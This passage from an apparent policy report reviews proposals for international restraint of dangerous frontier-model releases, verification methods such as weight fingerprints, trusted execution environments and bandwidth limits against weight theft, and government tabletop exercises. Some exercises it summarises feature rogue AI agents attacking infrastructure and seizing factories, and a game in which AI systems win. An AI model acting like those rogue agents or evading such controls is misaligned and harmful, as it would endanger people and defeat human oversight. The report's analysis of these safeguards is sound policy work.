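The threshold would not help much in a dispute. Proposals that Scholefield and her co-authors review put it anywhere from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ operations. Current frontier models almost certainly exceed all of these figures, so the threshold would not distinguish a dangerous model from the rest. Identifying a dangerous model depends on the audit, and Scholefield and her co-authors accept that no current evaluation can certify a model as safe.

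The paper discusses a suggestion from the researcher Luca Righetti that testers first work out what evidence would convince a sceptical official, then design a test to produce it. An example is a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts with the steps towards a biological weapon. This would be much more persuasive than a quiz, but it would probably take months, so testers would have to start well before the developer announces a release date.

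#### An agency backed by chips

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a system modelled on nuclear energy regulation in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Each country would regulate its own developers, and in one of the later steps, regulators could refuse to authorise a release until a model had passed independent tests. An International AI Agency would check that national rules met a common standard. A linked agreement would bar countries without certified rules from importing advanced chips.

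This gives the agency a stronger penalty than most international bodies have. Many of the parts and machines needed for advanced chips are available from only a few companies, so a country that wants to train frontier models would find it hard to buy elsewhere. By comparison, each of the controlled nuclear goods Belfield considers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

But a chip ban works too slowly to help in a release dispute, because a developer doesn't need new chips to publish a finished model. Belfield expects the institutions to take "years or decades" to build and concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if developers learned to train frontier models with less computation.

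The national part of the plan could be ready sooner. If the United States, China and the EU each had the power to delay a release for independent tests, they could settle many disputes by agreeing on the tests, without an international agency.

#### A halt to dangerous development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, has drafted the most restrictive agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also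 restrict some research, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computation.

The United States and China would initially be the only members of an executive council, so the council could change the rules without waiting for a hundred governments. Countries that refused to take part could face sanctions and visa bans, and members would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

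The draft agreement would prevent release disputes mainly by stopping developers from training the models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, was already trained with about four times as much computation as the draft would allow. The draft would do little about a finished model, since its main controls are on training and the chips needed for it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

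Their estimate of how much time each country's participation would gain is useful even to people who reject the plan. If only the United States stopped, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to stop together, it would probably take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. If these estimates are right, a short-term release agreement would need only those two countries at first, while a permanent one would need nearly every country.

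#### China's organisation

GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) gives the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization as one reason the US AI export drive is likely to matter more. The organization's members joined largely for access to AI, so it is an unlikely place to argue for holding back an open-weight model. It also has no known procedure for disputes over model releases.

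The table compares how the proposals would work in a release dispute. Unless noted otherwise, the times assume that governments or developers have already adopted the proposals.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | How fast | What happens to a refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 trusted partners | The US restricts a hosted model | US government | Days for a short list | Gets no access |
| Coordinated pausing | A model fails an agreed test | Developers, a shared auditor or the law | Hours or days | Bad publicity, breach of contract or a legal penalty |
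| Technology stability board | A planned release | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Conditional treaty | Training above a computation threshold | Network of safety institutes | Weeks; years to negotiate | A pause order that its home state enforces |
| International AI Agency | A country's rules fall below the standard | The agency, with national regulators | Months; years or decades to build | Loses chip imports |
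| Draft agreement to halt development | A prohibited training run or research project | Council led by the US and China | Possibly days; no political support yet | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None | Nobody yet | It asks for tools, not a decision | Nothing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | None known | Its members, led by China | No known procedure | Nothing known |

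### What other countries could check

A promise not to publish a model's weights needs no inspectors because anyone can see when a developer breaks it, although by then it is too late to prevent the harm. It is much harder to check whether a developer has privately given the weights to its country's military, kept a copy after promising to delete them, or gone on using the model internally.

Most research on verification concerns large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) focuses on chips because they are expensive, physical and made by few companies. A release agreement covers a model file that fits on a portable drive, so counting chips helps only indirectly.

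The times below are rough estimates based on Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 assessment. Some of the technology may have advanced since then.

| Question | Method | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Has the developer published the weights? | Look at public sharing sites | Hours |
| Is the published model the one that testers examined? | Compare digital fingerprints of the files | Hours, if the testers recorded one |
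| How many chips does a declared data centre hold? | Send inspectors and install cameras | Days, once the owner grants access |
| Has a developer broken its promise in secret? | Interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Days for interviews; a tip may never come |
| What can a foreign developer's private model do? | Test it inside a protected part of the chip | Weeks or months of preparation |
| Is anyone still using a withheld model internally? | Monitor every machine that could run it | Months or years |
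| Is a data centre secretly training a successor? | Audit its records, rerun some of the work or fit secure processors | Months to years |
| Does a hidden copy of the weights exist? | No reliable method | Unknown |

A digital fingerprint is a short number computed from a file. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so a developer cannot pass its tests with a harmless version and then publish a different one without being caught. But comparing fingerprints would also flag an innocent last-minute correction, so the parties should agree on how quickly testers will examine such changes.

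A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip, could solve a problem that British and American testers had with Kimi K3. It runs only code that both sides have approved and hides the test questions from the developer and the weights from the testers. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions fairly soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined government. If chips still can't, testers could use such a system for ordinary questions and withhold the most secret ones.

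Using secure processors to report what an AI chip is doing would require new hardware. One design might take less than two years to develop and test, and technicians could then fit it to existing chips. Someone would still have to install it in thousands of machines and persuade each government that the other had not tampered with it.

#### An illustrative example: slowing the theft of a model

Checking every running copy of a model is difficult, and Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to stop the weights from leaving a data centre and then watching that data centre closely. One simple measure is to limit how much data can leave the building. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, or about $1.25 \times 10^{13}$ bits. With outgoing data limited to one megabit per second, copying them would take

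$$\frac{1.25 \times 10^{13}}{10^{6}} \approx 1.25 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

or about 144 days. The same connection could carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second, enough for several hundred partners to use the model at once. So a limit of this kind suits trusted-partner access during a standstill. A service with millions of customers sends out so much text that a thief could hide the weights in it within days.

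The limit does nothing about copies already taken out, and it would not stop an employee from carrying one out on a portable drive. It would also need inspectors whom both sides trust to watch the connection. Still, engineers could probably set it up within days at a cooperative data centre, much sooner than new chips would arrive.

### How restraint ends

Negotiators tend to focus on how a restriction starts and leave its end vague. Finke looks at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds that none defines the conditions under which the whole treaty has achieved its purpose and lapses. They mostly explain how a single country may leave.

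Finke proposes four criteria for judging a condition that would relax limits on AI:

- **Accuracy:** the condition is met only when the danger has really been reduced, even if companies try to game it.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether it has been met.
- **Sovereignty:** each government keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind.
- **Precedent:** earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

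He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order makes sense for the agreement he has in mind, a five-year limit on training with a possible two-year extension. Verifiability probably deserves a higher place in a release agreement that lasts a few months, because the parties could easily use up the whole lead arguing over whether the danger had passed.

A fixed date is the easiest condition to verify, but Finke rates it low for accuracy because the danger may not have changed when the date arrives. A condition based on progress in preparation is more accurate. For a hacking model, the parties could end the restraint once defenders had repaired 80% of the vulnerable systems. If defenders repaired a quarter of the remaining systems each month, as in the earlier example, that would take about 5.6 months. With a four-month lead, someone else would release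 an equivalent model before the condition was met.

The public release of an equivalent model is a good end condition for a release agreement, and one that most treaties lack. Anyone can test published weights, so the condition is fairly easy to verify, and no government needs another's permission to act on it. The parties would have to agree in advance on which tests would show that two models are equivalent. They would also have to exclude copies of the withheld model, or a developer could end the agreement by leaking its own weights.

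#### Four months' notice against a lead of four to seven

Finke would let a country leave early in extraordinary circumstances if it gave four months' notice, about as long as an outsider with enough chips would need to build a data centre. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites require longer notice.

That notice period is very long for a model that already exists. The table shows how much of the lead would remain when a country's notice expired and its developer could publish.

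| Lead | Notice given at once | Notice given after two months of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Nothing left | An equivalent appears two months earlier |
| 5 months | 1 month left | An equivalent appears one month earlier |
| 6 months | 2 months left | Nothing left |
| 7 months | 3 months left | 1 month left |

Such a long notice period would help defenders, who would repair about 68% of vulnerable systems in four months at the rate used above, compared with 25% in one month. But the right to leave would be worthless to a developer with a four-month lead. Its government might then refuse to sign, or break the agreement instead of giving notice.

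The four-month notice period also fails in the case that most concerns Finke, an outsider catching up. An outsider that needs a data centre gives everyone some warning, but one with a finished model can publish it in an afternoon. Members would then wait four months for no benefit. An automatic end when an equivalent model appears would cover this case, and a shorter notice period of perhaps 30 days could cover the others. The US government has about 30 days for early testing, so other members could use the same time to test the model and warn their own companies.

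The wording of the withdrawal clause matters too. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many other members still do not recognise the withdrawal. A release agreement could avoid this dispute with one sentence saying that a state that suspends its withdrawal must restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

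### Objections to a wider agreement

States have occasionally reached agreements quickly, although critics can cite the G7's eighteen weeks as evidence that many governments cannot act in time. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, states negotiated a convention on warning each other about such accidents, and it came into force that October. The disaster had made the matter urgent, an existing agency hosted the talks, and the convention required little more than sharing information. Even so, six months is about as long as a frontier model keeps its lead. Governments therefore need to agree on a procedure before the next dispute, even if it contains only a contact point, a standard test and a two-week standstill.

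Secret cheating is a harder problem, because no inspection available today would prove that a developer had kept no copy of its weights. Better chips would not fully solve this. An agreement against publication can still work without such proof, because a hidden copy harms far fewer people than a public one. The lack of proof would probably defeat an agreement meant to stop a government from using a model for espionage.

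Critics also complain that restraint protects whoever is already ahead. If every developer pauses when the leader finds a danger, the leader is still ahead when they resume. Trusted partners gain an advantage over competitors, and a chip agreement gives the exporting countries power over everyone else's training. Belfield replies that rules for the largest training runs would affect only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. That answers the worry about start-ups but does not help a country that hopes to build its first frontier model. Short time limits would help more, as would applying the same conditions to every model that reaches a given level, including the leader's next one.

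Most countries have no part in these decisions. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the discussion of protecting young people online at the G7's October meeting, but not the one on AI security. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the June executive order provides for the US government to see a covered model before any other trusted partner, so even America's allies would see it later. The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started in 2023, has wider support, from 69 countries and the EU. But its main instrument is a voluntary questionnaire, which 31 organisations had answered by October, and it has no role in approving releases.

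Limiting the decision to a small group is defensible, because only a few governments can stop a frontier developer and each additional one takes time. Leaving other countries without a warning is harder to justify, because their hospitals and power companies run much of the same software and attackers will have the model on the day it comes out. A notice sent to every national cybersecurity agency at the start of a standstill would not slow the talks if it named the affected products without explaining the flaws. Countries that want more than a warning could get hosted access for their defenders.

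## How negotiators behaved in crisis exercises

Governments can use tabletop exercises to practise for a dispute over a dangerous model. Players take roles such as cabinet ministers or company executives and decide how to respond to an imaginary crisis, while a facilitator tells them what happens next. The exercises below put players in similar situations, such as criminals misusing a model or a rival country refusing to slow down, but none follows talks over a release date from start to finish.

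| Exercise | Designer | Sessions and players | Roles | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowGPT | RAND Europe, AISI and Mila | 3 sessions of 15–20 | A national cabinet | Two turns |
| Viral Uplift | RAND | 10 sessions, 119 players in all | US National Security Council | Two hours, two turns |
| Robot Insurgency | RAND | 4 sessions, 50 players in all | US National Security Council | Two hours, two turns |
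| Two Moonshots | RAND | 6 sessions, designed for 10–16 | US National Security Council | Two hours, two turns |
| Intelligence Rising | Researchers mainly from Cambridge and Oxford | 43 games, usually of 8–12 | Two governments and two companies | About four and a half hours on average |
| Pause games | AI Futures Project | 2 games that one player described | Governments, developers, safety researchers and AI systems | The second began about nine months before superintelligence |

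### RAND's European exercises

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played cabinet ministers whose government had funded and publicly backed the developer of a frontier model called FlowGPT. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers could at least negotiate with the developer, which depended on them for money.

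In the second turn, a competitor released an open-weight model with the same capabilities and few safeguards. The government lost its leverage because criminals could switch to it regardless of what FlowGPT's developer agreed to. Governments face this same problem when a developer's lead ends.

Shamir and colleagues write that six issues dominated the discussions, though their list has seven:

- when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis rather than a routine problem
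- how to act against a company the state has backed
- how to manage a risk that nobody can measure reliably
- how to prevent misuse of an open-weight model
- how to protect critical infrastructure
- how to use the crisis to build better institutions
- whether to share intelligence with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries

State backing made the first turn harder for ministers, because acting against the developer would mean admitting their own failure and damaging an asset they had paid for. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. This would work best if the original contract made the money conditional on disclosure, since a minister who threatens to withdraw funding during a crisis also threatens the national champion.

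Players found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad warning or silence. The American encryption warning of December 2026 was broad. But players had trouble deciding whom to advise, because national agencies had not already assessed which systems were most exposed to AI-enabled attacks.

Everyone in these sessions played a member of the government. The players could discuss what to demand from FlowGPT's developer, but nobody was there to refuse, make a counter-offer or threaten to leave the country.

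### RAND's Day After exercises

In RAND's American series, players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level members of the National Security Council. The players need no preparation. A facilitator playing the national security adviser asks them what to recommend to the president. The crisis usually gets worse in the second turn.

#### A virus designed with AI

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, causing a pandemic while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players, who were senior officials, analysts and subject specialists, debated whether it was better to restrict AI models or to pursue the people likely to misuse them. They also debated whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only increased it. Their highest priority was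 better surveillance and earlier warning of new diseases.

According to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential* (2026), the exercises suggested that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible. Players consistently turned to resilience instead, including medical countermeasures, partnerships with companies and ways to detect threats. They still saw a need to restrict access to AI and target malicious users.

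The scenario pushes players toward resilience because, by the time they meet, the virus is spreading and several groups are already trying to copy it. A government with ten days before a developer publishes a model can still contain the capability for a while, but it cannot develop a vaccine in that time. Building resilience, as the players preferred, is therefore good advice for the years before a dispute but offers little help during one.

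People who discussed similar dangers without playing through a crisis gave more weight to containment. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota summarise a one-day workshop that a Canadian think tank and the government's Privy Council Office held in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives considered five possible futures for AI and recommended, among other measures, limiting the development or spread of models that could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the findings as preliminary.

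#### An attack by rogue AI agents

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the robot insurgency scenario in *Infinite Potential* four times. In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

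The players' plans depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they would treat it as an act of war and respond forcefully, including around Taiwan. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and China's help quickly if it was a rogue AI. They could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so they also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected.

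Such measures would also be useful in a release dispute. In June 2026, for example, letting a short list of vetted defenders keep working on repairs would have made sense under most of the reasons officials gave for withdrawing Anthropic's models.

In every session, players wanted to shut down compromised systems but doubted that the government could. A shutdown would have required help from the companies, some of them foreign, that make and operate the machines. Every group also wanted a back channel to China, set up before the crisis, for discussing a rogue AI agent. The incident channel that the two governments have since announced could serve this purpose if it opens.

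Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view of the issues. They changed the scenario slightly between the four sessions. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and in one session nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. The results are more useful for identifying questions that intelligent people ask than for predicting how a cabinet would vote.

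#### A company that claims a breakthrough

The Two Moonshots exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), comes closer to a negotiation with a developer. Players first learn that China is spending $200 billion to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year. Definitions vary, but AGI roughly means AI that can match people at any intellectual task. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have achieved AGI and asks for government support.

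The players had to judge whether the claim was true and how long they had to respond. They heard the same briefing, but their estimates of the time available varied with what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to develop it would gain a major advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Others worried more about safety and were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

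### Intelligence Rising

In the game Intelligence Rising, players represent developers as well as governments. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, review 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The teams usually represent the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. Every team chooses two policy actions and decides how to use its AI researchers, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep some actions secret. The facilitator then works out the results, partly by rolling dice.

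The teams often raced each other to build an extremely powerful AI system. When the governments negotiated near the end, they usually failed to find terms both would accept. Hurried agreements often broke down, and cyberattacks or military conflict followed in the last minutes of the game.

In the few games where the parties agreed to slow down or develop the system jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it was complying. Usually at least one was not. Most players may still have been honest. If four parties decide independently and each has a 16% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is about 50%.

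No team delayed deploying its most powerful system because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Some teams agreed to pause development earlier, before anyone had such a system, and those games often ended better. Teams seem to have found restraint easier when nobody had a finished product to give up, but a release negotiation starts when the developer already has the weights.

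Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that governments reacted slowly and that companies got ahead of them. The rules partly produced this result, because the designers wanted companies to race ahead unless governments acted early. The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions, judged what the players' actions achieved and supplied the reflections for the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth, and many players already worked on AI risk or were training to.

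Most of the players, including those who represented China, were American or European. They usually portrayed China as more consistent than the United States about reducing catastrophic risks. These portrayals are better evidence of how Western players imagine the Chinese government than of how it would behave.

### Two games about a pause

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than forecasts, a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A player in two of the project's tabletop games has described what happened when one country was determined to arrange a pause.

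In the game based on a similar plan, the US government was more worried about AI and more competent than the player expected the real government to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other game, China's government was the worried and competent one, the United States and its developers behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and the AI systems won easily.

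The player explained the difference mainly by what each country could do without a deal. The United States was ahead, so it could offer China a share of the benefits and, if China refused, carry on and probably win the race. China accepted because its alternative was poor. When China proposed the pause, it had little to offer an American government that was ahead and did not care about the danger. It also could not get Brazil's support, because Brazil was afraid of opposing Washington.

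One of the organisers thought China could have pushed harder and sooner for a deal. The account covers only one game of each kind. The designers also chose how worried and competent each government would be, so the games can suggest what a determined government might achieve but can't be used to predict how determined a real one will be.

The dispute over Kimi K3 reversed the two countries' positions, because the finished model was Chinese. A lead in computing power helps a country bargain over who builds the next model, but gives it much less influence over a model somebody else has already finished.

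### Failures that recur

#### No agreed threshold for a crisis

The European players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Players in the viral scenario had to work out during the crisis what would justify escalation. An early sign of this problem is that officials cannot say which test result or event would change their advice.

The June talks over Fable 5 stalled for lack of such a threshold, and the planned US-China incident channel has none yet.

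#### Nobody with authority over the developer

In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a simulation of a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company. Some players represented US agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others represented China. Peter Huang, who took part, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events (Institute for Security and Technology, *Responding to the Unknown*, 2025). He doubted that any plan could cover every threat.

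An early warning sign is a plan that starts by asking the developer for help and has no second step. The June executive order on early testing was such a plan, since it disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* points out. The export letter to Anthropic was an improvised second step.

#### Foreign partners brought in late

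The European players needed international cooperation, but negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. In the robot insurgency scenario, players called most strongly for international coordination in the second turn, a week after the attack. They then said it would be difficult to set up communication so quickly and asked for plans prepared in advance.

Officials can spot this failure early by checking whether the agenda leaves foreign governments until after the main decision. This happened to the allies in June, but Britain's briefing on the encryption findings in December shows that officials can avoid the failure when they have an existing channel and some time.

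#### Time spent establishing facts

Players in several exercises needed technical evidence that their governments could not produce. The European cabinets relied on the developer's own assessment of FlowGPT, and the American players had to judge a company's claim about AGI. It is a warning sign when all the evidence comes from one company, whether the developer or a competitor.

More testing staff would help, but they also need access to the models. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* argues that Europe has legal authority over AI but, unlike Britain, has no testing body that companies and security agencies trust with sensitive frontier models. That argument fits what the European players asked for, but Britain still lost early access to Mythos 5.1, which shows that a testing body also needs an agreement on access.

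Establishing the facts can take up most of the time even when testing goes well, as it did with Kimi K3. During the days of testing, officials could decide how they will respond to each possible result, as a cabinet in an exercise could plan for each possible attacker while waiting for the intelligence agencies to name one.

### Where the events of 2026 differed

In June the White House acted first and argued about the evidence afterwards, whereas the exercises suggest that officials will be slow to act while the facts are unclear. The players in Two Moonshots who wanted to bypass normal procedures were closer to what the White House did than those who asked for better assessments first.

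The governments also faced different political consequences. Ministers in the FlowGPT exercise hesitated over a company they had funded, whereas the Trump administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. China's position with Moonshot was closer to that of the ministers, since local officials had promoted Kimi K3.

Anthropic and OpenAI each settled with the US government within weeks, so their late talks went better than those in the game Intelligence Rising. The stakes were much lower than in the last turn of the game, whose winner may dominate the world. Both companies also expected to need the government's cooperation for their next models, while players have no next model once the game ends.

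In November 2026, four months after RAND published the results of the FlowGPT exercise, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came fairly close to the scenario in the exercise's second turn. A cabinet in the exercise faced the open-weight model one turn after the first crisis, but real governments had about five months between Anthropic's June release and Moonshot's. They could have used that time for the review of exposed systems that the players lacked.

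### What an exercise can and cannot show

Exercises are a good way to find missing procedures. One session is enough to discover that nobody knows whom to call in Beijing, or that two ministries each expect the other to contact the developer. Exercises can also reveal options that officials have overlooked, especially when different groups play the same scenario and one thinks of something the others did not. Girven, who works on RAND's series, sees it as a way to get structured feedback on a field that is still largely speculative.

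Crisis exercises cannot show how likely an outcome is. In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed its most powerful system for safety. If the games were a random sample of real decisions, one could be 95% confident that developers would delay less than about 7% of the time. Yet Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights in August. Those models were far less powerful than the system in the game, and their developers lost much less from a few weeks' delay than the players stood to lose.

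Real leaders also face pressures that players do not. A volunteer who recommends shutting down a national champion does not have to explain the decision to parliament or to the company's employees. A two-hour session is too short for officials to get tired, change lawyers or wait three days for another agency to answer.

Testing whether a new procedure works would take far more games than researchers usually run. Suppose a standard capability test and a two-week standstill raised the share of games ending in agreement from 30% to 60%. Researchers would need roughly 40 games with the procedure and 40 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 12 players a game, that is nearly 1,000 people. Smith and colleagues plan a smaller test, repeating their scenario with a capability that players had requested, such as a quick way to identify the attacker.

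Developers would have to take part in a realistic exercise on a release dispute, and they have joined government officials in an exercise before. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that more than 50 AI experts from companies, the US government and foreign government offices spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Virginia practising how to share information during an AI-related incident. By October 2026, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for a public revolt after a catastrophe, most likely a large cyberattack, according to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026).

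To simulate a dispute over a model's release, organisers could give the developer's team a launch date, a competitor close behind and private test results. Separate teams would play the developer's home government, a rival government and an ally, each with limits on what it could order. The exercise should have a fixed deadline, and the developer should be free to release the model at any moment.
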